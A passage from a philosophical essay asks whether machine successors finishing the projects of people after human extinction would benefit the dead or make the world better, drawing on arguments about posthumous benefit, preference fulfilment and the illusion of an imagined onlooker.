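Another reason to leave out the past comes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who suggested that we could think of utilitarianism as self-concern extended to everyone. If people care about their own future and not their past, utilitarians might likewise look only to the future. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that a fact about human psychology should settle a question about morality. He adds that Rabinowicz himself later saw the difficulty of explaining why we should not also identify with people in the past. In Parfit's example, an exile is still distressed when he learns that his mother's suffering is over, which suggests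 that we often do.

If the antemortem view is right, the proof makes Ana's life go better, even though her life is over before the successor begins its work. This benefit affects the ranking only if we compare whole histories, because neither ending contains any well-being after the last death. Comparing whole histories seems right here, because the question is whether humanity's story as a whole goes less badly if a faithful successor follows.

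Redefining fulfilment would not help settle this. *whether to care about the desires of the dead* points out that we could use a concept of fulfilment that requires the person to be alive, or one that does not, and doubts that either is the "true" one. If we chose the stricter concept, we could no longer say the successor fulfils Ana's wish, but we would still have to decide whether it is better, for her or for the world, that what she wanted comes about.

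People who are not utilitarians may also resist the step from what is good for a person to what is good overall. Suppose a tyrant spent years planning a huge statue of himself and died before work began. Building it might be good for him, but many people would deny that it makes the world better, because he did not deserve it. This does not undermine the fourth step of the dominance argument, which applies only when the outcome is no worse in any other way. But it means that not every benefit to the dead makes the world better, and that a successor which granted all wishes equally might do some harm.

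We can also connect wishes to overall value without appealing to well-being. Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguishes valuing the *fulfilment* of a preference from valuing its *object*. On the second view, the proof itself has value because Ana wanted it. The faithful successor could then improve the world even if it did Ana no good.

Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that utilitarians can accept this, because they would have to add up the values of very different things. They would also have to explain why things do not gain or lose value whenever people's preferences change. The second difficulty matters less here, because people have the same preferences in both endings and nobody is left to change them. The first remains, since Ana's proof and Chen's machine-free universe have little in common. It is also unclear why wanting something should give it value if the person who wanted it does not benefit when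 it happens. The suggestion that finishing human projects has impersonal value avoids this problem, because it locates the value in the project's goal.

### Value in the eye of the onlooker

Perhaps the comparison rests on an illusion. When we imagine machines placing the last stone of a cathedral, we imagine seeing it. We admire the building, feel relieved that it was finished, and mistake our reaction for something good about the scene, in which nobody admires anything. In her Vox report, Samuel makes a similar point against people who rank species from a cosmic point of view, writing that value is "always value *to* someone".

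This is a strong objection to the claim that the cathedral is good in itself. It is very hard to imagine a building without imagining how it looks, so our intuitions about unseen beauty are not very trustworthy. The same is true of intuitions about a silent library or a perfect theory that nobody understands.

It has much less force against posthumous benefit, which *is* a benefit to someone. Ana was conscious, and the proof mattered to her. Tomasik begins the argument about Chris and Dorothy with a lifeless universe of stars and planets, and finds it intuitive that nothing matters there. Tomasik suggests that ethics begins to apply once a being cares about something. The universe after human extinction may look just like the lifeless one, but billions of people have lived in it and cared about what would happen.

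Tomasik pictures our wishes about the outside world as invisible strings that other people can break without our noticing, for example by reading a friend's private diary while she is in the shower. A dying grandfather's wish about his money is a harder case. Tomasik finds it counterintuitive that anyone could violate a man's preferences after his death, but leans towards thinking they can, because the grandfather wanted something to happen in the world, not just to believe it would. Someone who shares this view can see value in finishing the cathedral without imagining a spectator, because finishing it fulfils the wishes of the people who wanted it built.

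Imagining the plain ending can mislead us too. We may feel lonely or sad when we picture an empty earth, but nobody there is lonely. The successor may appeal to us partly because we imagine it as company on an otherwise silent planet. Anyone who suspects this in herself can ask whether she still prefers a faithful successor to an indifferent one, since both would provide the same imaginary company.

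Thinking about Ana's life is a better test than picturing the two landscapes. She spends decades on the same work in both versions, but it leads to a proof in only one. Was her life any better for her in that version? Partridge would say that we are attributing our own knowledge to her, as he thought readers did in Feinberg's libel case. We do know something Ana did not, but that does not make our judgement an illusion. We also know more than Nagel's betrayed man, and many of us think we are right to pity him.

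*AI Successors Worth Creating* has a thought experiment that removes the onlooker in a different way. In it, we could live much longer as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, and finish an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. The commentary predicts that few of us would choose this, which seems right. But people may refuse only because they think unconscious years would add nothing to their lives. They could still be glad for a friend, or a machine, to finish the book after they died.

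Most novelists would still mind that nobody would read it, but Ana's wish needs no audience.
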